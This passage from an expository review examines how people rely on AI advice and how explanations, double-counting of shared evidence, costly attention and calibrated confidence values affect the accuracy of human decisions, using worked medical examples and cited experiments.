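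To tell such cases apart, Schoeffer and colleagues define the quality of reliance, Q, as where a person's accuracy falls between the lowest and highest possible at her level of adherence. In the hypothetical experiment, Q is 1 for the first explanation and 0 for the second. Their claim that Q does not depend on the AI's accuracy, and can therefore be compared across studies, is not quite right. Someone who follows an AI with 70% accuracy at random has a Q of 0.7 if she follows 30% of its recommendations and 0.3 if she follows 70%, though she discriminates equally badly in both cases. As with discrimination loss, it helps to compare Q with the value that random following would give. Schoeffer and colleagues calculated a Q of 0.29 for one earlier experiment with explanations and 0.53 for the group without explanations in another. Random following would have given 0.33 and 0.43, so only the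 second group did better than chance.

The second experiment also tested explanations that highlighted either gendered words, which lowered adherence from 59.6% to 56.5%, or task-relevant words, which raised it to 61.0%. Q stayed between 0.50 and 0.53. The explanations changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell when to follow it.

The upper limit in this framework is more demanding than the constrained benchmark of Guo and colleagues because it assumes that the doctor somehow knows which AI recommendations are right. If she follows the AI on 70 of the 100 disputed scans, the upper limit is 90 correct answers, while the constrained benchmark is 72. A score below 90 is therefore not evidence that she has overlooked anything.

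### What explanations changed in experiments

Guo and colleagues applied their decomposition to data from the LSAT experiment of Bansal and colleagues, where explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal agent would have, but this reduced their performance very little, because the constrained benchmark was almost as high as the full one. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. Warning people to trust the AI less would therefore not have helped much. Guo and colleagues suggest explaining when the AI tends to be right instead of how it reached its answer.

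The size of the discrimination loss depends on how researchers estimate the benchmark. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated every question as a separate signal. For the scans, this method gives a meaningless benchmark of 100. It would also raise the constrained benchmark at 70% reliance to 90, so Doctor A would seem to lose 36 points to poor discrimination instead of 18. But when Guo and colleagues grouped similar questions together and repeated the analysis, poor discrimination was still the main source of loss.

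On the hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal agent gained only slightly from combining the two, so the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity. Guo and colleagues also found that reliance loss was similar whether people saw a heatmap or a statement of the AI's accuracy, but discrimination loss was smaller with the statement. They conclude that the accuracy figure helped people work out when to follow the AI. It could have, for example if people kept their own answer only when they felt more than 87% sure. But the figure was the same for every review, and people who saw it followed the AI more often than people who saw the heatmap. As with Doctor B, following the AI more often could by itself have reduced the measured discrimination loss.

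A third reanalysis covers an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. They did not necessarily discriminate worse, since Doctor B's losses would change in the same directions if she went back to following the AI on 70% of scans.

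*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested whether more persuasive explanations lead people to follow an AI more. The 320 participants judged from short profiles whether someone earned above a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. They saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly, although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive ones would raise it more. The increase was marginal for the somewhat persuasive explanations, and reliance tapered off with the extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

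None of the explanations changed accuracy significantly. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions. A small, indiscriminate rise in trust would be hard to detect anyway. If an AI is right 70% of the time, people who follow five percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions gain only two points of accuracy. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the explanations failed to improve discrimination than that they made it worse.

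*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that natural-language explanations significantly raised adherence to right advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. Although only the first change was significant, the increase in adherence did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the experiment provides no evidence that explanations improved discrimination.

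The LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues is the best counterexample. People who saw explanations by ChatGPT-5 agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, both the highest rates of the four groups. A shift in trust alone cannot produce this pattern, because people who followed the AI more often would have corrected fewer of its mistakes. The explanations may have helped people solve the questions themselves, which is as good for their scores as knowing when to trust the AI. However, the groups were small, and even with the best explanations people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

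## When people combine evidence wrongly

When a doctor follows an AI in the wrong cases, she may have made her mistake earlier, when she combined its evidence with her own. An ideal agent never loses from seeing an informative signal because it gives the signal the right weight, but a real person can weight it wrongly and end up further from the truth than she started.

Amin and colleagues split the benefit of AI assistance into two parts. The first is the marginal value of the AI's signal, v(*A* | *H*), which is what an ideal agent with the person's knowledge would gain from it. The second is a penalty for misusing it:

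realized benefit = v(*A* | *H*) − E[L(best decision, actual decision)]

The penalty is the average loss L, such as squared error, between the person's decision and the one an ideal agent would make from the same evidence. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the person does worse with the AI than without it. A better AI may not improve decisions, because people may also misuse it more.

The formula holds for squared error and a few related losses. For other payoffs, the penalty is still the person's shortfall from the ideal agent, but it isn't a simple distance between two decisions. The formula also assumes that people working alone make the best use of what they know. If they don't, the AI can help them by more than its marginal value, as seems to have happened in the house-price experiment.

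### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a test gives a result that is four times as common among the sick as among the healthy. The doctor should put the probability of disease at 80%. She then consults an AI that was given only the same test result, and it also reports 80%. The AI's report gives her no new evidence, but if she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by 4 twice, gets 16 to 1, and puts the probability at 94%.

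This mistake, called *correlation neglect*, is treating sources that share evidence as if they were independent. It does no harm if treatment makes sense above 50%, since she would treat the patient either way. But if treating a sick patient gains one point and treating a healthy one loses nine, treatment makes sense only above 90%. At the correct probability of 80%, treatment loses an average of one point (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so she should not treat. Because she believes the probability is 94%, she treats and loses an average of one point, even though the AI's advice was perfectly calibrated.

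Decomposing the error in her stated probability leads to the same conclusion. The expected squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.18. The marginal value of the advice is zero, so the whole increase is the penalty, (0.94 − 0.80)² ≈ 0.02.

The scan example leaves out cases where the doctor and the AI agree. With a 90% threshold, those cases matter too, because agreement can lead the doctor to give a treatment she should have avoided.

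### Low, intermediate and high overlap

Usually the person already has only part of the AI's evidence. That share is the overlap coefficient, written λ below. In Amin and colleagues' model, a person estimates a quantity, such as how far a disease has progressed, and the loss is squared error. Each piece of evidence is the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise. The *precision* of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error. Let τ₀ be the precision of the prior, τ_H that of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. The person knows all three and weights each source by its precision, which would be correct if the sources had nothing in common. The expected losses are

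person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

person with AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The term 1/T is the loss she would have if the sources really were independent, and the other term is the cost of overlap. Comparing the three losses gives two thresholds for the AI's precision. The person does better with the AI than without it once τ_A exceeds

τ_aug = (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

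The AI alone does better than the person with the AI once τ_A exceeds

τ_auto = [τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / 4λ

The assisted person can do best only if the first threshold is below the second, which requires an overlap of less than

λ̄ = 1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H))

In this example, the prior and the doctor's evidence both have a precision of 1, so λ̄ is 75%. The table shows the value, penalty and net gain for an AI as precise as the doctor, as percentages of her loss when she works alone.

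| Overlap | Marginal value | Penalty | Net gain | Doctor with AI does best if τ_A is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23.1 | 0.9 | 22.2 | below 2.56 |
| 60% | 11.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 | between 0.40 and 1.21 |
| 80% | 5.3 | 7.5 | −2.2 | never in this range |

When overlap is below 50%, most of the AI's evidence is new to the doctor, so even a weak AI helps her. The doctor and the AI get the best results together until the AI becomes so precise that it does better alone.

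When overlap is intermediate (between 50% and λ̄), a weak AI makes the doctor's decisions worse, so she should work alone. A somewhat better AI adds enough new evidence to outweigh the double-counting, and the doctor does best with the AI. Above the second threshold of AI quality, the AI alone does best.

When overlap is high (above λ̄), the doctor with the AI is never the best choice. The doctor alone does best when her evidence is more precise than the AI's, and the AI alone does best when its evidence is more precise.

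Amin and colleagues conclude that if the AI keeps improving, automation eventually outperforms a person assisted by the AI at any level of overlap. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people do not learn. An ideal agent with access to the AI would never do worse than the AI alone. A doctor who saw how her cases turned out might notice that the AI's agreement meant less than she had thought. The model also assumes that the AI draws new evidence at random from a fixed pool, which keeps overlap constant as the AI improves. Giving the AI a new kind of input that the doctor lacks could reduce the overlap.

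### When distrust helps

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the model to yes-or-no questions and add a second kind of error. Their trust parameter β multiplies the weight a person gives the AI's evidence, so β = 1 is full trust and β = 0.5 means she gives it half the weight. For someone who neglects correlation completely, an AI is harmful if its capability is below

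τ_aug = τ_H (β + 2λ − 2) / β

At 90% overlap and full trust, the AI must be at least 80% as capable as the person to help her. At half trust, it needs to be only 60% as capable, because she gives less weight to the evidence she is counting twice. But she also gains less from a strong AI. At 50% overlap and half trust, the AI alone does better than she does with its help once it is 1.41 times as capable as she is, compared with 1.62 times at full trust.

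With full trust, these thresholds match the earlier model's when the prior carries no information (τ₀ = 0). In that case λ̄ is 100%, so unless the overlap is complete, there is some range in which the assisted person does best. The worst of the three patterns therefore requires the person to have an informative prior.

Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with help from one of two older models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. Across 2,199 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, too low to test the theory's prediction that high overlap is harmful. The researchers rejected complete correlation neglect, but they could not estimate precisely how much of the overlap people took into account.

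The trust estimate of 0.285 suggests that people gave the AI far too little weight. But Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right over up to 50 attempts, a record the participants had not seen. The low estimate may therefore reflect reasonable uncertainty about how reliable the AI was on a given question rather than a failure to use good evidence.

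A simulated rule that chose between the person's answer and the AI's, using the person's confidence and the AI's record, raised accuracy with GPT-4o from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the real participants. Kong and colleagues think this is because the participants could read Llama's answers and judge its reasoning. If so, the text gave them information that a reliability figure for the question did not.

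### Radiologists and chest X-rays

The best study of how professionals combine an AI's evidence with their own is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In it, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They saw an X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI, CheXpert, was a neural network trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and it did not use the clinical history. Since many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers scored answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

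They ran the experiment in three ways:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

The first version avoids any effect of radiologists remembering a patient. The other two let the researchers compare a radiologist's beliefs about the same patient with and without the AI.

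The AI model CheXpert was better than 78% of the radiologists at separating patients with a condition from those without it. Seeing its predictions influenced the radiologists, shrinking the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. An ideal agent would not have become less accurate in either case.

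To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a weighted version of Bayes' rule:

log-odds with AI = *b* × (log-likelihood ratio of the AI's signal) + *d* × (log-odds without AI)

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the AI's signal is if the condition is present than if it is absent. An ideal agent has *b* = *d* = 1 and calculates this ratio *given what she has already seen*. In the version that fitted best, *b* was 0.26, *d* was 0.88, and the ratio was calculated without the radiologist's own reading. Two versions that included the reading fitted much worse. Radiologists therefore seem both to have given the AI too little weight and to have wrongly treated its signal as independent of what they had seen themselves.

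With these weights, the doctor in the 4-to-1 example would reach odds of 4^0.88 × 4^0.26, or about 4.9 to 1, a probability of 83%. She would report this whether the AI is only repeating her test or has equally strong evidence of its own, because she doesn't distinguish between the two cases. In the first case, the right answer is 80%, and her two mistakes nearly cancel out. In the second, the right answer is 94%, and she misses most of what the AI's evidence could have added.

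A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, so she is no worse off than if she had ignored it, and underweighting cannot explain the harm by itself. She can move in the wrong direction if she neglects the dependence between the AI's prediction and her own evidence. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI puts the probability at 30% for one of them. On its own, this is evidence for the condition because it is above the 10% base rate. But a radiologist who has seen a shadow and believes the probability is 60% might do better to lower her estimate, because the AI analyzed the same shadow and rated it less suspicious. If she treats the 30% as independent evidence, she raises her estimate instead.

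Agarwal and colleagues estimate that neglecting the dependence would reverse the correct direction in 22.5% of cases. In those cases, the AI increased the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the specialists' verdict by 0.042, whereas it would have reduced an ideal agent's gap by 0.085. They also calculated that the best system would give most cases to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. This resembles the high-overlap pattern.

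It is less clear that the weighted formula describes how people think. For example, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) attributes the underuse of AI in fact-checking more to people's overconfidence in their own judgment than to doubts about the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports a different problem. In its experiment, 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. They gave a probability, saw an AI's recommendation ("more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21"), and could then revise their answer. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, people changed their answers most when the AI contradicted a strong belief and hardly at all when it confirmed one.

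The weighted formula predicts smaller changes for strong beliefs than for moderate ones, even when the AI contradicts them. Two other rules fitted the average answers better. In one, people who already agree with the recommendation keep their belief unchanged, and everyone else moves part of the way to the nearest belief that agrees with it. On average, people who already gave a probability above about 62% that someone was over 21 did not detectably change their answer when the AI agreed. A doctor who behaved like this would stay at 80% in the 4-to-1 example and so would not double-count. The experiment is a reason not to assume that people double-count whenever an AI agrees with them, but it does not overturn the radiology result, because these participants saw recommendations without probabilities.

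### What an explanation could repair

If double-counting is the problem, the doctor needs to know which evidence the AI used. Suppose the AI reports odds of 12 to 1, combining a factor of 4 from the test she has already seen with a factor of 3 from a blood marker she has not. Multiplying its odds by her own 4 to 1 counts the test twice and gives 48 to 1, or 98%. If an explanation separates the two factors, she can multiply her odds by only the new one and reach the correct 12 to 1, or 92%.

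An explanation that only makes the AI seem more trustworthy could do the opposite. In the example where the AI repeats the doctor's test, her low trust kept her estimate at 83%, but full trust would raise it to 94%, past the treatment threshold. A saliency map that highlights the same shadow she noticed might have this effect if she takes it as confirmation.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) studies a related mistake, *naive advice weighting*, and tests a simple way of showing people what information an algorithm uses. People who make this mistake average their own prediction with the algorithm's, always using the same weights. Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units and a manager predicts 140. If her prediction is higher because of a promotion missing from the algorithm's data, and she is right about the promotion's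 effect, she should stay at 140. If it is higher only because she has misjudged the season, which the algorithm has already taken into account, she should move to 100. Averaging with equal weights gives 120 in both cases.

In the first online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. The bias toward naive weighting increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the second, participants had *feature transparency*, meaning they knew which features the algorithm used but not necessarily how it used them. This helped them judge when to depart from the algorithm and reduced their error by 25%. A third experiment encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of information it didn't have, which reduced error by 34%.

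These gains are large for such a modest disclosure, and they make feature transparency one of the more promising kinds of explanation. It should work best when the inputs have names and the person can easily tell what is missing from the list, as with a promotion. It is harder to apply to X-rays, because the radiologist and the AI look at the same image. Agarwal and colleagues told all their radiologists that CheXpert used only the X-ray, but in the best-fitting model the radiologists still treated CheXpert's predictions as independent evidence. Radiologists would probably need to know what the AI had found in the image that they had missed. The ILIV-SHAP highlights in the house-price experiment were an attempt at this kind of explanation, with mixed results.

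## When attention is costly

A doctor can weigh every piece of evidence correctly and still make worse decisions with an AI's help. Reading a patient's history or ordering another test takes effort, and once she has the AI's answer, she may reasonably decide that looking further isn't worth it. Her decisions get worse if she would have learned more by looking than the AI told her. The models of double-counting leave this out because they assume the AI doesn't change what she finds out for herself.

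### How much to find out

Economists study this trade-off with *rational inattention*, a theory that grew out of Christopher Sims's 2003 work. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2023) starts from the observation that people cannot process all the information available but can choose what to pay attention to. In the theory, a person can investigate anything in any amount of detail, and she picks the investigation whose expected payoff most exceeds the effort it takes.

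The usual measure of effort is the reduction in uncertainty. For beliefs that give each state a probability *p*, the *entropy* is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all states (with natural logarithms). It is zero when she is certain and highest when all states are equally likely. The cost of an investigation is then

cost = λ × (entropy before − average entropy after)

Here λ is the price of attention, which is high for someone who is tired or in a hurry.

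Take a doctor who knows only that the AI is right on 60% of the disputed scans, but who can investigate each one, for example by reading the patient's records. Let λ be 0.91 points. When the question is yes-or-no and a correct answer earns one point, her best plan is to investigate until her certainty reaches

e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

which is 75% here. If she is already that certain, she should not investigate at all. At 60% she investigates every scan. She ends up 75% sure that the AI is right on 70 of them and 75% sure that it is wrong on the other 30, so she gets 75 right. Her effort costs her the equivalent of 10.1 points.

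Now a display gives her the probability that the AI is right, 80% on clear scans and 30% on blurred ones. She follows the AI on the clear scans without investigating and gets 48 of the 60 right. She still investigates the blurred scans and gets 30 of the 40 right. Her score rises to 78, and the cost of her effort falls to 1.8 points. She gains only 3 correct answers from the display, compared with 16 for someone who couldn't investigate, because it mostly replaces work she was already doing.

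### Yes-or-no questions

In this model, the machine's input can't lower the decision-maker's accuracy, however much effort attention takes and even if the machine sometimes makes mistakes. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) prove this in *Human and Machine* for decisions with two states and two actions where a correct answer is worth the same in either state.

Machine input can still increase one type of error and make people work harder. In the main model, the machine accurately checks for one of two conditions that must both hold. Suppose patients have a disease only if two findings are both present, and 120 of 800 patients have it. A hurried physician who stops investigating once she is 75% certain is already 85% sure that any given patient is healthy, so she declares everyone healthy without investigating. She is right about 680 patients and misses the 120 who have the disease.

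The machine checks for the first finding. It rules out the disease in 560 patients and leaves 240, half of whom are sick. The physician is now completely unsure about these 240, so she investigates them and gets 180 right. In total she is right about 740 patients instead of 680. Missed cases fall from 120 to 30, but false alarms rise from 0 to 30, and she now makes some effort where before she made none. If a false alarm leads to dangerous surgery, patients may be worse off overall despite the better accuracy.

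According to *Human and Machine*, the machine increases people's effort when they are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking. By contrast, a physician with enough time to reach 95% certainty would investigate all 800 patients without the machine, and using it would cut her effort by about a third.

The guarantee on accuracy depends on being able to investigate in any amount of detail. In an appendix, Boyacı and colleagues consider someone who can only buy tests that are right 70% of the time and cost 0.1 points each. If she starts at 50%, she buys one test and is 70% accurate. Now suppose that a perfectly accurate machine settles the question in one case out of six and otherwise leaves her 60% sure of one answer. At 60%, a test would improve her accuracy by exactly what it costs, and in the example she skips it. Her average accuracy is then

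5/6 × 60% + 1/6 × 100% = 66.7%

So free and accurate information has made her decisions worse. The result doesn't depend on how she breaks the tie. If the machine left her 62% sure, she would strictly prefer to skip the test, and her accuracy would be 69.4%.

Boyacı and colleagues find this prediction implausible and treat it as a reason to prefer rational inattention over models with fixed tests. But doctors often have to choose from a short list of tests of fixed quality, so the example may describe their situation better than the theorem does.

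### The convexity criterion

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) extends the analysis to more states and actions. It distinguishes the *gross payoff*, which is the expected payoff of the final decision, from the *net payoff*, which is the gross payoff minus the cost of investigating. People maximize their net payoff, but a hospital that audits diagnoses sees only the gross payoff.

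Let G(*p*) be the gross payoff of someone who starts with belief *p* and then chooses the investigation with the best net payoff. Advice moves her from her prior to one of several new beliefs, and these must average out to the prior. If she moves to belief *p*₁ with probability *t* and to *p*₂ otherwise, the advice changes her gross payoff by

*t* G(*p*₁) + (1 − *t*) G(*p*₂) − G(*t* *p*₁ + (1 − *t*) *p*₂)

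G is *convex* if the average of its values at any two beliefs is never below its value at the average belief. If G is convex, no advice can lower the gross payoff. If it is not, the average falls below that value for some pair of beliefs, and an AI whose advice leads to exactly those two beliefs makes decisions worse.

For the doctor with the scans, G is her probability of being right, which is 75% if she investigates and higher if she is already more than 75% sure. At her prior of 60%, G is 75%. The display moves her to 80% on six scans out of ten, where G is 80%, and to 30% on the other four, where G is 75%. G then averages 78%, a gain of three percentage points. With the fixed-quality test, G falls from 70% to 60% as soon as she stops using the test, and this drop makes G non-convex.

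Chen and colleagues prove that G is always convex with two states and a free choice of investigation. This holds for any number of actions, any payoffs and a broad family of effort costs that includes entropy. With two states, advice can only make one more likely and the other less, so it can change how much someone investigates but can't move her from one question to another, as it can with three states.

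### How advice ends a useful investigation

In the main example, a physician decides whether to treat each patient. Treating a severe case scores 3 points, treating a mild case scores 1, and treating a patient with a contraindication (a condition that makes the treatment harmful) loses 3. Not treating scores 0. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have severe cases, 300 have mild cases and 600 have the contraindication. The price of attention is 1.

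An AI then identifies the severe cases perfectly but doesn't distinguish between the other two groups. The physician treats everyone it flags. Among the rest, one third are mild and two thirds have the contraindication, so treating a patient without investigating would lose 1.67 points on average. She leaves them all untreated and stops investigating.

| Per 1,000 patients | Mild treated | Contraindicated treated | Severe treated | Gross payoff | Cost of effort | Net payoff |
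|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 133 | 9 | 86 | 364 | 244 | 120 |
| With AI | 0 | 0 | 100 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| With AI, investigating the rest as before | 133 | 9 | 100 | 407 | 141 | 266 |

The advice lowers the gross payoff by 17.6%, although the AI is never wrong and the physician understands it perfectly. She now treats all the severe cases and harms nobody, but she misses the 133 mild cases that she used to find.

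The last row is not in the paper but follows from its model. If she had kept investigating the patients the AI didn't flag, the AI's advice would have raised the gross payoff by 43 points instead of lowering it by 64. But that 107-point improvement would have required 141 points of effort. Investigating was worthwhile only when it could find severe cases as well as mild ones.

Whether the advice did harm depends on what the effort represents. If the 244 points are staff time that the hospital can use for other patients, the net payoff is the right measure and the AI is a success. If they measure only how tedious the physician finds the work, patients are worse off for the sake of her convenience.

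Advice never lowers the net payoff when entropy measures the effort of investigating, but it can with a different measure of uncertainty. Chen and colleagues give a variant of the treatment example, with a new prior and signal, in which advice lowers the gross payoff by 22.5% and the net payoff by 21.1%. Since the physician could still carry out her old investigation after hearing the advice, the net payoff can fall only if the advice makes that investigation take more effort on average. It is hard to say how often advice has this effect in practice.

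Making a poor AI somewhat more informative can also lower the payoff. Suppose the AI in the main example identified severe cases among only a random share of patients and gave no information about the others. As that share grew, the gross payoff would fall steadily from 364 to 300. If the AI then revealed the exact condition of a growing share of patients, the payoff would rise towards 600, passing 364 when that share reached about 21%. Every step makes the advice more informative in Blackwell's sense. The initial fall in payoff does not contradict his theorem, because the physician finds out less for herself as the AI tells her more.

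### Attention drawn to routine cases

Even when advice doesn't end an investigation, it can do harm by moving attention from important distinctions to unimportant ones. Chen and colleagues describe a triage task, similar to a nurse's, with four categories. Recognizing any of the three serious categories earns 30 points, and recognizing a routine case earns 5. Each serious category makes up 12.7% of cases, and the other 62% are routine. The penalty on attention is very high, with a λ of 100.

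Without advice, even a blind guess at a serious category earns 3.8 points on average (12.7% × 30), while answering "routine" earns 3.1 (62% × 5). The best plan is therefore to never answer "routine" and to put all effort into telling the serious categories apart.

In 80% of cases, the AI's advice raises the probability of a routine case to 70% and lowers the probability of each serious category to 10%. A blind guess of "routine" is now worth more (3.5 against 3.0), so the person answers "routine" 85% of the time and puts less effort into the serious categories. In the other 20% of cases, the serious categories become more likely and the person investigates much as before. The net payoff rises from 4.19 to 4.35 points per case, but the gross payoff falls from 4.594 to 4.567.

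That is a loss of only 0.6%, and the conditions for it are narrow. When the task is to name the right category and entropy measures the cost, advice can't lower the gross payoff if all categories are worth the same or if there are only three of them. (The treatment decision escapes this result because it has three states but only two actions.) For other cases, Chen and colleagues provide a test. Write *w* for the points a category is worth and E for e^(*w*/λ). Advice can do harm if a category *k* can join the ones a person already distinguishes and

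*w*ₖEₖ / (Eₖ − 1) < [sum of *w*ᵢEᵢ / (Eᵢ − 1)²] / [1 + sum of 1 / (Eᵢ − 1)]

where the sums run over the categories she already distinguishes. In the triage example, the left side is 102.5 and the right side is 103.7. If recognizing a routine case were worth more than about 7.2 points instead of 5, no advice could do harm.

### Advice that is easier to read

So far the person has understood the advice without effort. Chen and colleagues also consider the case where interpreting it takes effort. Many explanations are meant to make an AI's answer quicker to understand, which in this model reduces that effort. This can make decisions worse, although one would expect it to improve them.

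In the treatment example, suppose interpreting the AI's output costs more per unit of information than investigating the patient directly. The physician then ignores the AI, investigates as before and gets a gross payoff of 364. If interpreting the output becomes free, she reads it and stops investigating, and her gross payoff falls to 300.

Advice that takes moderate effort to read can lead to worse decisions than advice that takes no effort or advice that is too hard to be worth reading. In another example, someone picks one of three ordered categories and scores 4 minus the squared distance from the right one. Her expected score, before subtracting any effort, is 3.71 when the advice is too hard to be worth reading and 3.47 when reading it takes no effort. At a level of effort in between, it falls to 3.45, because she reads the advice superficially and learns less from it than she could,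 but enough that she stops looking for information herself.

If reading took no effort, an AI that could reveal the exact state should do so, because the person would then always choose the best action. When reading takes effort, full disclosure may not be best. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies a well-meaning adviser who cares about the quality of the decision but not about the reader's effort. The paper shows that full information is always best only if the decision involves a single issue. With several issues, the adviser may do better to withhold some information so that the reader pays attention to the rest.

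### Recording what people look at

Chen and colleagues prove that advice can do this kind of harm, but they have no data on how often it does. They chose the numbers in their examples to produce the harm, though they show that in the treatment and triage examples it persists when those numbers change slightly. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that AI predictions can crowd out human effort, so the basic ingredient of the harm does seem to be real.

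The physician in the treatment example interprets the AI's advice correctly, but her score fell when she saw it. Researchers who recorded only her decisions could easily conclude that she trusted the advice too much and teach her when to doubt it, which wouldn't help. Making the follow-up test cheaper might help, as might requiring someone to check every patient the AI does not flag.

Chen and colleagues therefore recommend recording follow-up tests, record reviews, verification and searches alongside final choices. They also suggest reporting accuracy separately for each category, because an overall figure can hide a shift of attention from serious cases to routine ones. Some experiments could easily collect such data. In *Show me the evidence*, for example, a log of participants' clicks on the AI's evidence would show whether an explanation made them check less.

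Someone who checks less may have made a sensible trade-off or may have misunderstood the advice. For example, a physician would also stop ordering tests if she wrongly thought that "not severe" meant "no benefit from treatment." Asking her how likely an unflagged patient is to be a mild case distinguishes the two explanations, because only a physician who understood the advice would answer one in three.

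The same data would improve estimates of what an explanation could add. If people investigate less once they see the explanation, a pilot without explanations overstates the information they will bring to the decision. In the treatment example, someone who assumed the physician would keep investigating as before would have predicted a 43-point gain from advice that actually caused a 64-point loss.

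## Confidence values as signals

A confidence value gives the reader a probability directly, and developers usually try to calibrate it. But a calibrated value can be useless, and even an informative one can mislead a doctor who has her own evidence.

### What calibration adds

An ideal agent with no other signal can treat a calibrated confidence value as her posterior and switch actions when it crosses the decision threshold, which is 50% for the scans.

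Höltgen (2026) proves in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that acting on probabilities in this way gives the best total payoff if the probabilities are calibrated within each group of cases that have the same payoffs. Calibration over all cases together is not enough. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk, and the true rate is 50% among the 50 young patients and 10% among the 50 old ones. If a missed case loses 10 points in a young patient and 1 point in an old one, a hospital that treats nobody would expect to lose 165 points but would actually lose 255.

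As already noted, a constant forecast of 60%, the base rate for the disputed scans, is calibrated but has no value for individual cases. A standard breakdown of the mean squared error of a forecast shows what it lacks:

mean squared error = *p*(1 − *p*) − resolution + calibration error

Here *p* is the base rate. *Calibration error* is the average squared gap between the displayed probability and the observed frequency. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between the observed frequency and the base rate, so it is high when the display separates cases with different chances of success. These are the figures for three displays on the 100 scans:

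| Shown on clear / blurred scans | Calibration error | Resolution | Mean squared error | Correct if taken at face value | Correct for ideal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 60 | 60 |
| 80% / 30% | 0 | 0.060 | 0.180 | 76 | 76 |
| 95% / 55% | 0.039 | 0.060 | 0.219 | 60 | 76 |

The last display is overconfident, but it separates the scans as well as the second one does. An ideal agent knows that "55%" means 30% and loses nothing. A doctor who takes the numbers at face value follows the AI on every scan and gets only 60 right. Calibration adds no information, but it lets people use the information without knowing the AI's track record and limits how far a self-interested designer can mislead them.

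Two calibrated displays with the same resolution can each be better for a different decision, because resolution is only a summary. One calibrated display is at least as good as another for every decision only if its probabilities are a *mean-preserving spread* of the other's, meaning that they have the same average but are more spread out. This is Blackwell's condition applied to probabilities, and the constant forecast ranks last under it.

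Low resolution is a practical problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from people and from GPT-5-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken. They recalibrated the confidence of both and used it to choose between the human and AI answers to each question. This got 69.3% of the test questions right, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect choices would have added 8.9 points to the AI's score. The AI's confidence was distributed similarly over its right and wrong answers, so the researchers could not use it to identify those questions. This is low resolution, which recalibration cannot fix, although Xu and colleagues partly blame poor calibration.

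People may also respond differently to two displays that carry the same information. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time and were then tested without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy, another saw a recalibrated version, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers. Recalibration made the probabilities more extreme without changing their order, so an ideal agent would have learned practically the same from either version. But only the people who saw the cautious version became better calibrated themselves. Their calibration error fell from about 0.06 to 0.04.

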